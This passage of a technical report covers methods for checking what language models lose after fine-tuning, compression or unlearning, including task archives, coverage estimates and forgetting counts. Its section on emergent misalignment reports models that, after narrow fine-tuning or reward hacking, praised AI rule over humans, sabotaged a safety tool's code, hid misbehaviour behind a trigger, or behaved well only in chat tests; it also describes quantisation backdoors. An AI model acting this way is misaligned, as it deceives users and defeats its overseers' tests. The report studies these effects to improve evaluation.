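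5. **Storage.** The software adds the family to the archive as a discovered capability or a failure, and the next round begins.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both roles for 5,000 rounds, which the paper calls generations. The novelty filter kept 1,330 task families, which the researchers grouped into 25 clusters ranging from legal texts to recipes. In one failure, GPT-4o was asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12. But it solved a new version of a well-known logic puzzle with 17 clues. The run cost $450, or about $0.10 per generated task and $0.34 per family kept.

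People judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. Automatic and human scoring agreed with an F1 of 0.86. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of automatic passes that people accepted with the share of human-accepted answers that passed automatically. Automatic scoring erred more often by passing wrong answers than by failing right ones, and agreement was lowest on tasks that people rated very difficult. As rated difficulty rose, the success rate fell steeply under human scoring but stayed roughly level under automatic scoring. An evaluator who relied on the automatic scores would therefore be too lenient on the hardest tasks.

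The archive also depends on which model writes it. When Lu and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 families in 46 clusters, many about subjects such as quantum-inspired biology and invented languages. Shorter GPT-4o runs with three different random starting points covered roughly the same topics, so the method is stable, but all three runs would miss any kind of task that GPT-4o tends not to propose. None of the main run's 25 clusters is about laboratory safety or deliveries. To get tasks in those areas, the chemicals firm would have to seed the archive with examples of its own work, and the result would not show how often staff need each task.

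| Source of the list | New uses | Rare uses | Uses nobody has asked for yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational inventory | Missing until someone revises it | Present if they belong to a known job | Present if people already do the task without AI |
| Usage logs | Present once enough people try them | Lost in short samples and under privacy thresholds | Missing |
| Automatic generation | Possible | Possible, but with no measure of frequency | Possible, within what the generator can think of |

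### Re-running the archive on a damaged model

Lu and colleagues also gave all 1,330 families to Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, with the same instructions and scoring rules. Llama succeeded on almost nothing that GPT-4o had failed. It fell furthest behind on multi-step reasoning and came closer in imaginative writing. Lu and colleagues were comparing two separate models, but the same procedure can compare a model with a damaged version of itself. The evaluator builds the archive with the undamaged model as the subject, freezes the archive, runs the damaged model on it, and compares the results family by family.

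The comparison has to be made task by task because totals can hide losses. Suppose that the reference model passes 180 of 200 tasks and the changed model passes 170. The difference of ten could mean that the model lost ten tasks and gained none, or that it lost 18 and gained eight. With r = 1 for a task that the reference model passes, d = 1 for one that the changed model passes, and 0 for failures, the share lost is

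> number of tasks with r = 1 and d = 0 ÷ number of tasks with r = 1.

In the second case it is 18/180, or 10%, although the overall score fell by only five percentage points. The list of the 18 lost tasks is more useful than either percentage because it shows where to test next.

AC/DC, a successor to ACD developed at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, already stores results in this form. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes how it creates new models by merging existing ones while a large model generates tasks for them. Each model receives a skill vector, a row of ones and zeros showing which of the shared tasks it passed. The purpose is to collect models with different strengths, but subtracting a model's vector after damage from its vector before damage would also show what it had lost.

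Dai and colleagues also improve the quality of the tasks by requiring the scientist to attempt its own task before the software accepts it, and by removing any task that no model in the population could solve. An evaluator testing for damage must include the reference model in that population. If the population contained only damaged versions, the software would remove the tasks that none of them could still do, which are the ones the evaluator is looking for.

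An evaluator would need to change several other details of ACD. With five attempts and a pass mark of 60%, a model could drop from five successes to three and still count as capable, so the evaluator should store every attempt. The reference model also needs a second run, because some of its passes will have been lucky, and on those tasks even an undamaged model would sometimes appear to have lost an ability. The damaged model should not be the judge, because it might accept its own mistakes. ACD also scores both refusals and dangerous answers as zero, whereas an operating envelope counts only harmful failures.

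A frozen archive can reveal abilities that the model has lost, but it contains only tasks written for the reference model. Lu and colleagues therefore also started a fresh run on Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o adapting the tasks to the weaker model. This run produced 1,395 new task families and revealed failures of a different kind. On one logic puzzle, Llama repeated the same few clauses until it ran out of space. A fresh run on a changed model could likewise uncover new faults, as well as new abilities, which further training sometimes adds. Such a run would still search broadly, whereas evaluators of unlearned models can aim the search at knowledge holes near the forget set.

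Llama 3 8B is weaker across most of the archive, so the gap is easy to see. Unlearning may remove only a few facts. Testing two tasks per family could easily miss such a loss, and the Llama comparison doesn't show how often that would happen.

### How complete can the list be?

With usage logs, an evaluator can estimate how much is missing. The method comes from work on codebreaking by Alan Turing, which his colleague I. J. Good developed and published in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal in a trap is to belong to a species they have not yet caught. If n is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of species seen exactly once, then

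> chance that the next observation is a new species ≈ n₁/n.

An evaluator can treat each request as an observation and each task family as a species. Suppose the firm with the open chat window draws 200 requests at random from its logs and sorts them into families.

| Times a family appears in the sample | Number of families | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 8 | 48 |
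| 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Total | 34 | 200 |

Twelve families appear only once among the 200 requests, so the chance that the next request belongs to an unlisted family is about 12/200, or 6%. This works because the next request is in much the same position as one of the 200 would be if we hid it. The hidden request's family would be missing from the other 199 only if that request was its sole member, which is true for 12 of the 200.

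The 34 families therefore cover roughly 94% of requests, and about 6% will fit none of them. The operating envelope needs a rule for such requests, however long the list grows. The number of missing families can't be determined from this estimate, since the 6% could consist of one overlooked family or several hundred tiny ones. The estimate also gives every request equal weight, so a question about explosive peroxides counts the same as a request for a birthday message.

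The formula assumes that requests are drawn independently from an unchanging mix. A sample from May would mislead anyone planning for April's tax questions, and a sample from the old model may mislead anyone planning for the new one. The formula also requires the complete log. Handa and colleagues' threshold of 15 conversations removes every task that appears once, so applying the formula to their published list would give n₁ = 0 and suggest that no tasks were missing. The firm has to count the tasks that appear once before it applies any privacy filter.

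With automatic generation, about 20% of the scientist's proposals still passed the novelty filter after 5,000 rounds, and Lu and colleagues reasonably conclude that ACD had not exhausted GPT-4o's abilities. This 20% measures something different from the 6%, and is not the chance that the next task is new.

The 6% describes what users ask for, while the 20% describes what a generator proposes when instructed to avoid what is already in the archive. Each proposal depends on earlier ones, so they are not independent. The species are not fixed either, since the filter may accept a task as new because it is harder than its neighbours or because the subject failed it. A generator could keep up the 20% rate indefinitely by producing increasingly exotic variations while users went on asking for the same 34 things. It could also run out of new tasks while users kept finding them. Applying the Good–Turing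 formula to the archive would be meaningless, because the filter is meant to remove repeats. If it worked perfectly, every family would appear once and the estimate would always be 100%.

Software testers have met the same difficulty. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it fail. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats each input as a captured animal and each newly exercised behaviour of the software as a species, and uses Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new. This works when the fuzzer draws its inputs in the same way throughout, but many fuzzers learn from inputs that turned out to be interesting. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the ordinary estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for such fuzzers, and proposed corrected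 ones. ACD also adapts, but its archive lacks the counts of repeated finds that these methods need.

In research on language models, the estimate has so far been more useful for facts than for tasks. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) relates how often a model invents certain kinds of fact to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. This result concerns what a model could have learned and doesn't indicate whether a list of tasks is complete.

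An evaluator can test a generated list against real use by taking requests that played no part in building it and counting how many fit a task family on the list. If 285 of 300 fit, the list covers about 95% of current requests, even if the novelty filter was still accepting new tasks when the run ended. The other 15 can seed the next run.

### How finely to divide the work

Every count in the previous section depends on what the evaluator treats as one family. If the firm sorted its 200 requests into "writing", "questions" and "data", no family would contain only one request, and the list would look complete. If it treated each request as a separate family, the estimated chance that the next request belongs to a new family would be 100%. The evaluator has to choose the size of the families to suit the list's purpose, which is to decide where the system may keep working.

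Families that are too broad hide local damage. In ACD's results, GPT-4o, though undamaged, passed 68 of 69 families in scientific reasoning and experiment design but only 17 of 31 in advanced mathematics. Someone who combined the two groups as "science and mathematics" would see 85 passes out of 100 and might let the model do both jobs. A model that had lost much of its mathematical ability through compression could produce the same total.

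Very narrow families would solve this problem if the number of tests were unlimited. If a system passes n independent tests without a harmful failure, the 95% upper bound on its rate of such failures is roughly 3/n, so lowering the bound to 2% takes about 150 faultless tests per family. That means 600 tests for the chemicals firm's four jobs and about 200,000 for a list as long as ACD's. ACD's two tasks per family would leave the upper bound at 78% even if the model passed both. Repeating those two tasks five times would add little, because it would show how consistently the model answers them, not how it handles others. Language models can write the extra tests cheaply, but if a chemist needs five minutes to check each safety answer, checking 150 answers takes twelve and a half hours.

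Researchers who study AI agents have not agreed on a standard size for a task either. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe that papers claim general ability for agents that move objects indoors, agents that do so indoors and outdoors, and agents that handle many kinds of website. They propose a shared hierarchy of tasks, perhaps based on an official classification of industries. Each claim would state where it falls in the hierarchy, such as web tasks, then travel, then ticket booking. This would make claims easier to compare, but a level that works for comparing agents may be too coarse to show damage.

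An agent's tasks are also hard to list because software may divide its work into pieces that no user would recognise as tasks. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index explains that Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller calls to the model, which the classifier then labels as separate tasks. A booking to deliver a drum might similarly appear in a log as an address search, a stock check and a form submission, and each step can succeed even if the drum goes to the wrong site. For an operating envelope, a task instance should be large enough to include the harm, so the whole booking should count as one task.

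Within those limits, the evaluator should split a family of tasks when its parts differ in how much harm a failure would do, their conditions of use, or how likely the change is to have damaged them. For example, contract summaries that a buyer checks belong in a separate family from those that go straight to a client, even if the model produces both in the same way. Summaries of contracts for solvents and for office furniture can stay together unless there is reason to think the change affected one more than the other.

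A hierarchy like Clio's lets the evaluator start with broad groups of tasks and look more closely where failures are concentrated. If there are fifty small groups, the system will do badly on a few by chance, so the evaluator should retest any weak group with fresh tasks before concluding that the weakness is real.

Such a search can find only failures that the first tests happened to include. In the earlier example, one safety question in a hundred concerned solvents that form explosive peroxides. A random sample of 150 safety questions has a 22% chance of including none of them. Collecting 150 peroxide questions from the logs would take about 15,000 safety questions, which the firm may take years to receive. A model can write them in minutes from the safety data sheets, and a chemist can discard the unrealistic ones. Adding 150 peroxide questions to 150 ordinary ones would make the topic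 half of the test, although only one safety question in a hundred concerns it, so the firm has to report the results separately or weight them by how often such questions arise.

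## Experiments on models changed by fine-tuning and compression

A benchmark score can stay the same when a model loses some abilities and gains others. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning may now fail 60 that it used to get right (7.5% of the 800) and get right 60 that it used to fail. If the losses are in solvent storage and the gains are in film trivia, the assistant is worse for the chemicals firm even though its score hasn't changed.

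In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 256 medical exam questions, then tested it on four unrelated sets of 512 questions about science, common sense and arithmetic. On average, the model's answers changed from right to wrong on 3.56% of the questions and from wrong to right on 3.61%, so its accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

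### Counting lost answers

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to each item before and after training for almost 30 combinations of model and training. It defines forgetting as the share of all items that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and gains as the share that change from wrong to correct.

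Their tests are multiple-choice, so a lucky guess can look like knowledge. If a model guesses right before training and wrong afterwards, it appears to have forgotten something it never knew. Harmon and colleagues therefore estimate how many losses luck would produce, assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. With accuracy a,

> share of lucky answers = (1 − a)/(k − 1),

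because random guessing produces k − 1 wrong answers for every right one. If the 1,000 questions have four options each, the 200 wrong answers imply about 67 lucky ones, so the model really knew about 733 answers. The estimate of losses due to luck is then

> share of lucky answers before × share of wrong answers afterwards.

Here that is 6.7% × 20%, or about 13 items. Subtracting them from the 60 leaves 47 real losses, about 6.4% of what the model knew. (In the paper's own illustration, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The formula reduces a raw loss of 10% to 8%, although the text gives about 6%.)

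This correction is probably too small. It assumes that the model is no more likely to get a question wrong after training if it guessed the answer before, but a model that did not know an answer often still does not know it. If the model knew the same 733 answers both times and guessed again at the other 267, about 50 of its 67 lucky guesses would become errors, and about 50 errors would become lucky guesses. Guessing alone could then explain most of the 60 losses.

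Real models do not guess evenly among the options, and a model that always gives its most likely answer may repeat the same guess, so no formula can determine the effect of guessing. Running the reference model a second time, with the options in a different order, measures this effect directly, and comparing task archives requires a second run anyway. The second run also captures randomness in how the software generates text. Harmon and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness, so even an unchanged model might have given different answers in two runs.

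The results differ by type of training. The base models in the table have learned only to continue text, while instruction tuning teaches a model to answer requests.

| Training | Starting model | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| More text about code or mathematics | Base | Low to moderate in most subjects | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Base | Low to moderate, highest in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
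| Worked reasoning | Base | Similar to instruction tuning | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Worked reasoning, little data | Instruction-tuned | Low | Low |
| Worked reasoning, much data | Instruction-tuned | Varied | Varied |

These losses are milder than much of the earlier research reported. The subject labels need care because "Culture", where some of the largest losses occurred, consists of only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations. In the last row, models trained narrowly on code lost a lot, while models trained on a broader mixture lost less and gained more. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the differences.

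The details of training can matter as much as its type. Cho and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on 1,024 examples of a new task, judging the stance of a text, and varied only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest rate, accuracy on the new task rose by 12.0 points, and the model kept 97.0% of its previously correct answers on other tasks. At 30 times that rate, accuracy rose by 9.7 points and the model kept 82.2%. At 100 times the lowest rate, accuracy on the new task fell and the model kept only 32.9%. A supplier could accurately describe all three versions as "fine-tuned on 1,024 examples".

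### Which abilities fine-tuning damages

Item-by-item counts show how much a model has lost, but the tests still determine which losses an evaluator can see. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, assembled a set of tests that covers more than knowledge. They divide behaviour into three groups:

- **What the model can do** if someone asks in the best way. This includes knowledge, reasoning, staying faithful to a source, and coping with rewording or another language.
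- **What it does by default**, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it covers, and how long its answers are.
- **How it carries out instructions**, including required formats, tool calls, citations, long documents, and commitments made earlier in a conversation.

The chemicals firm's jobs involve all three. A contract summary depends on how much the model covers by default, and a delivery booking depends on tool calls and on retaining the site the user named two messages earlier.

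CapTrack uses 28 existing benchmarks, some of them with reworded questions, missing text or a required output format. The paper reports about 19,300 test samples, but the sample counts in its list of benchmarks add up to 14,541, perhaps because some items appear in several versions. A language model judges 14 of the 52 measures, and when the researchers tried other judges, the measured changes varied by only about one percentage point.

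Thede and colleagues used two methods to train seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical material mixed with general data. Instruction fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same request.

After training on legal data, the largest model, Qwen 3 Next 80B, scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. A firm that checked only the first two scores would have approved the new version for all staff, including those who write in other languages.

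These percentages are relative to the original model's score, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as −10%. CapTrack sorts them into five bands. The examples in the table are family averages after instruction fine-tuning on legal data.

| Band | Relative loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 1% | Qwen's coverage of the key points in an answer: −0.9% |
| Minor | 1–5% | Llama's knowledge and skills: −4.3% |
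| Moderate | 5–10% | Llama's use of tools: −7.2% |
| Major | 10–20% | Llama's consistency over several turns: −16.6% |
| Catastrophic | Over 20% | Llama's multilingual robustness: −29.4% |

An operator cannot use the bands as limits on harm, because CapTrack records no loss if accuracy falls from 99% to 98.1%, even though errors almost double. Thede and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a model with a high starting score looks more stable than one with a low starting score after the same absolute loss.

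Some losses would be hard for a user to notice. After instruction fine-tuning, citation accuracy fell by 4.6% to 8.2%, depending on the model family. The models still produced citations in the right format, but more often cited the wrong source. Tool use got worse mainly on tasks that needed several turns, so a test of single tool calls would have missed most of the damage.

Other changes count as losses in CapTrack but might be harmless or even welcome in use. Answers from Llama and Gemma models became more than a third shorter. When the researchers removed the question from the end of a long text, Gemma models became 54.9% less likely to attempt a response and refused more often. Such a refusal would not be classed as a harmful failure in an operating envelope, although asking for the missing question would be more useful.

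### Why the training method matters

Instruction fine-tuning did far more damage than DPO. To check whether the data were responsible, Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same amount of data, mix of subjects and learning rate. The average loss was under 3% with DPO and 12.7% with instruction fine-tuning. DPO probably does less damage because it compares the new model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original throughout training, which discourages large changes.

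DPO after instruction fine-tuning also reversed some losses. Llama's ability to follow instructions, for instance, had fallen by 13.5% and recovered to within 1.7% of the original. A model may still reach its recovered score in a different way, for example by padding its answers, and Thede and colleagues do not settle whether this happened.

Suppliers can limit damage in several ways, but they still need to retest the model afterwards. Averaging the new weights with the old ones, or training only a small set of added weights, preserved more old abilities but made the model learn less of the new task. General training data did not consistently cause less damage than legal data, and larger models were not consistently safer.

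Rehearsing old tasks during training looks more promising. When Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the stance task, accuracy on four other tasks fell by an average of 4.3 points. Mixing in examples from four old tasks, none of them among the four tested, turned that loss into a gain of 0.9 points. Rehearsing only one old task reduced the loss only to 4.0 points. In a separate experiment with a fixed number of training examples, rehearsal reduced both the worst loss and the gain on the new task.

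DPO does little damage on average, but it made Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests. A supplier might choose DPO for its low overall damage and still deliver a less safe model.

### When safe behaviour fails separately

Earlier studies showed that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals, as happened to the web agents that Hahm and colleagues trained. Training a model on a narrow bad habit can also affect its behavior more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for or what a bored person might do.

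On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous advice and praise for AI rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions, so neither figure is an estimate of how often users would get such answers.

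In the comparison groups, models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer-security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause misbehavior, which seems to have depended on the assistant deceiving the user.

An ordinary safety test could miss this change. The fine-tuned models still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them, so a refusal benchmark would have shown only mild damage. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote flawed code only when the request contained a particular marker. On the eight questions, this version gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and almost never without it, so an evaluator who did not know the marker would have missed the problem.

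The effect is not limited to code or to GPT-4o, since other groups have reproduced it with different data and models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, while 99% were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

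In these experiments, the researchers deliberately made the training data bad. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), from Anthropic, came closer to ordinary development. After researchers gave a model information about how to cheat, it learned to cheat on programming tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in training. It then misbehaved in other ways, and in one test tried to sabotage the code of a safety tool in 12% of runs. Further safety training on chat-style requests made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Good behaviour in chat tests would therefore be weak evidence that the chemicals firm's system can book deliveries safely.

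The damage is often easy to reverse once someone has found it. Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. They also linked the change to patterns inside the model, which might help detect it, as a later section discusses. For the chemicals firm, the risk lies in its own training data. If it fine-tunes the assistant on old helpdesk replies and some of them recommend unsafe shortcuts, it should also test the assistant's behaviour outside laboratory safety.

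### What compression changes

Compression also changes which questions a model answers correctly. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues at Microsoft counted answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they called flips. They compared models that store each weight in 16 bits to versions compressed by quantisation, which uses fewer bits per weight. In their main example, six quantisation schemes hardly altered accuracy on seven tasks, but all except a mild 8-bit scheme produced many flips.

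A model answers a multiple-choice question by assigning each option a probability, and compression shifts these probabilities slightly. If the original model strongly preferred one option, its answer stays the same. If it barely preferred the right option to a wrong one, a small shift can make the answer wrong, and an equally small shift can correct an answer that was narrowly wrong. These losses and gains roughly cancel, so the score changes little.

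An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can use them to choose test questions. Suppose the firm's original model gave the right advice on storing ether with a probability of 51% and the wrong advice with 49%. It would pass a test that records only its most likely answer, just as it would if the probabilities were 95% and 5%, but compression is much more likely to damage the answer when the split is 51% to 49%. Questions with narrow margins and serious consequences deserve the most attention after compression.

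A flip count adds losses and gains together, so the 60 losses and 60 gains among 1,000 items make 120 flips, though only the losses should worry an operator. It also leaves out changes between two answers that are both scored as wrong. If the assistant used to answer a question with "I don't know" and now recommends the wrong container, the flip count stays the same, even though the new answer can hurt someone and the old one could not.

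Compression can also change behaviour far more than a rounding error suggests. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes models built to behave normally at full precision but write insecure code or insert chosen content once a user quantised them. This was an attack, and accidental damage is unlikely to be so well hidden. But it shows that a supplier's test of the full-precision model is not evidence about the compressed file that a customer runs. CapTrack could also test compressed models, but its researchers have so far applied it only to models after further training.

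### Losses that come from the test

Sometimes a model keeps an ability that a test fails to elicit. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions they examined did worse on common-sense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. The deficit appeared only when the models reasoned at length before answering, although it had looked like forgetting and seemed too consistent to be chance. When the researchers repeated 300 of the questions and asked for only the letter of the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the originals.

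Testing 12 versions gave false reassurance because all of them took the same kind of test, and testing another the same way would not have helped. Asking for a letter was not generally better either. On logic questions, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

Missing answer lines caused another apparent loss of ability. The researchers asked each model to write its final answer on a separate line, but the fine-tuned Qwen model failed to do so on 24% of the Greek items. It scored 83.3% in mathematics, compared with 92.9% for the original. Among responses that included the line, the fine-tuned model scored 95.8% and the original 96.0%. This comparison may overstate the fine-tuned model's ability if it tended to omit the line on questions it could not solve, but much of the 9.6-point gap clearly came from the missing lines.

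Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the models forgot almost nothing, but they work for the company that trained the models, and some of their results suggest otherwise. Even among responses with an answer line, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 4 points lower than the original on common sense, though this result comes from a single training run. When a Greek question came with an instruction to reason in English, the original always complied, while the released version complied on 44.8% of items.

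Harmon and colleagues had the same difficulty with coding models. With an ordinary chat prompt, the models appeared to have forgotten a great deal, largely because they answered factual questions with programs in which the answer was hard to find. The apparent loss was much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples showing the expected form.

Scoring software can also create apparent losses. One version of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's scorer took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer, so it could record D for a model that chose B and then explained why D was wrong. On one set of questions, this error produced a false difference of 29.8 points between models. Another scorer marked correct answers wrong because it read 114.200, the Greek way of writing 114,200, as 114.2.

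A researcher who wants to know what a model has retained should discard losses that disappear when the question takes another form, but an operator should be slower to do so. If the chemicals firm's staff ask questions in chat and get worse answers than before, the assistant is worse for them, even if it could have answered correctly in multiple-choice form. Testing a second form of the question is useful mainly because it suggests a remedy. If the knowledge is still there, a new prompt or answer form may be enough, whereas lost knowledge requires a different model, more training or a reference document.

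### Designing a before-and-after test

The evaluator therefore needs to ask each question in the form users will use, and to repeat at least the questions whose answers changed, using a second form. The scoring also has to separate harmful failures from visible ones. Suppose the 1,000 questions at the start of this section were laboratory-safety questions, and the firm sorted every answer this way.

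| | Right afterwards | Visible failure afterwards | Harmful failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 740 | 45 | 15 |
| **Visible failure before** | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| **Harmful failure before** | 10 | 5 | 35 |

The model still answers 800 questions correctly, having lost 60 correct answers and gained 60. But harmful failures have risen from 50 to 70, or from 5% to 7%. Of the new harmful failures, 20 are on questions where the model used to respond that it could not help, and 15 are on questions it used to get right. A count of lost correct answers would miss those 20 and would combine the 15 with 45 losses that the user can see.

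Next, the firm needs the same table for two runs of the unchanged model, to see how many answers change without any damage. A later section covers how to test statistically whether the remaining difference is large enough to matter. Someone should also read a sample of the changed answers before anyone trusts the totals. Harmon and colleagues discovered by reading individual answers that some models had embedded their answers in code.

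Repeating the same training can produce a noticeably different model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights. The three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. CapTrack's repeated evaluations test the same trained model again, so they would not reveal this variation. Some of the differences it found between model families may therefore be due to chance in training.

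This variation matters less for an operating envelope, which covers a single version, than for research on training methods. But repeating the training produces a new version, even with the same data and settings.

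## Experiments on models after unlearning

Unlike fine-tuning and compression, unlearning comes with a forget set that records what the model should lose. An evaluator can test the model on this set first, then on increasingly distant knowledge that unlearning should not have affected. The evaluator also has to check whether the unwanted knowledge is gone, a problem that does not arise when the damage is accidental.

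### How developers make a model forget

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the next token in each training text more probable. *Gradient ascent* reverses this adjustment for the forget set, making those texts less probable. The method has no natural stopping point, because a text can always become less probable, and the weights it alters also serve other purposes. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that it therefore tends to disrupt unrelated knowledge. Developers usually limit this disruption by also training on a *retain set*, texts that the model should still handle well, or by penalising any departure from the original model's predictions on those texts.

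*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. NPO uses only the worse answers, which it takes from the forget set, and trains the model to make them less probable. The updates shrink as these texts become less probable than they were in the original model, which makes training more stable than with gradient ascent.

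Other methods disturb the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. The best known, RMU, pushes the activations for forget-set texts towards random noise and keeps those for retained texts near their original values. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that appears when the model detects a hazardous context, rather than from removing knowledge. If so, a harmless question that produces similar activations could trigger the same noise and get a garbled answer.

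Developers can also train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the target. This changes the model's answers but may leave its knowledge intact.

### How far the damage spreads

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages by topic into ten domains and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 forget sets separately in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using each of three algorithms: gradient ascent without a retain set, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the target tokens. They then tested every unlearned model on its forget set, on other passages from the same domain, and on the nine other domains.

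Their main measure was perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the text it is reading:

> perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table gives the results for Llama under gradient ascent and for a separate test in which the model answered multiple-choice questions based on the passages.

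| Text tested | Perplexity, as a multiple of the original | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other domains | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

The damage looks much worse when measured by perplexity than by accuracy on the questions. Perplexity counts every token, including turns of phrase, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires the model to know enough to pick the right option. Even on the forget set, the model answered 52.1% of questions correctly, so it had not forgotten most of what the test covered, although some of those answers will have been guesses. The difference between 3.6 and 2.9 points is small, and Su and colleagues give no margin of error. The question test is therefore good evidence that the forget set suffered most, but weak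 evidence that nearby knowledge suffered more than distant knowledge. The falls in accuracy are also net figures, so larger losses may have been partly offset by gains.

The perplexity results followed the same order for every combination of model and algorithm, but the amounts varied widely. Gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied perplexity on that set by only 1.05 to 1.65. A method that hardly affects its target will usually do little harm elsewhere, so a supplier's claim of low collateral damage means little without a measure of how much the model forgot.

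Other experiments also suggest that unlearning does less damage to material farther from its target. For *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions on topics at increasing distances from hazardous biology. Accuracy fell most near the target under all eight unlearning methods they tried. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that, among individual retained examples, those whose internal representations lay closest to the forget set changed most.

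Rinberg and colleagues also found nearly identical patterns in four models, and suggest that the spread depends on the unlearning method rather than the model. Su and colleagues' figures for gradient ascent give some reason to be cautious about this, because they differ between Llama (5.20) and Qwen (12.85), although perplexity and accuracy measure different things.

For the chemicals firm, these results suggest testing questions about incompatible waste solvents first, because they are close to chemical-weapons knowledge, and contract summaries later. The results do not justify skipping the summaries, since Llama's perplexity more than doubled even in distant domains.

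### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues also tried to predict collateral damage before anyone runs the unlearning. They wanted a measure that allows for how strongly the model forgot its target, so they divided one change by the other:

> collateral damage ratio = log(perplexity multiple on the tested text) ÷ log(perplexity multiple on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and a ratio of 1 means that performance worsened as much on the tested text as on the forget set. The averages in the table above give ratios of about 0.81 for the same domain and 0.54 for other domains.

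The predictor receives 80 numbers that describe the forget set, the text to be tested and the relation between them, such as their lengths, the variety of their vocabulary and the distance between their average embeddings. It uses nothing from the unlearned model. The embedding distance was the strongest single signal, and text farther from the forget set tended to be damaged less. Damage tended to be greater when the forget set's documents were long or its passages resembled one another.

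Su and colleagues tested three kinds of statistical model as predictors. Using nine of the domains, they repeatedly trained the models on eight and predicted the damage in the ninth. They kept the tenth domain for a final test. The table reports R², the share of the variation in damage that the predictor explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Each row shows the kind of predictor that did best on the nine domains and how that kind did on the tenth.

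| Model and algorithm | R² on nine domains, each left out in turn | R² on the tenth domain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
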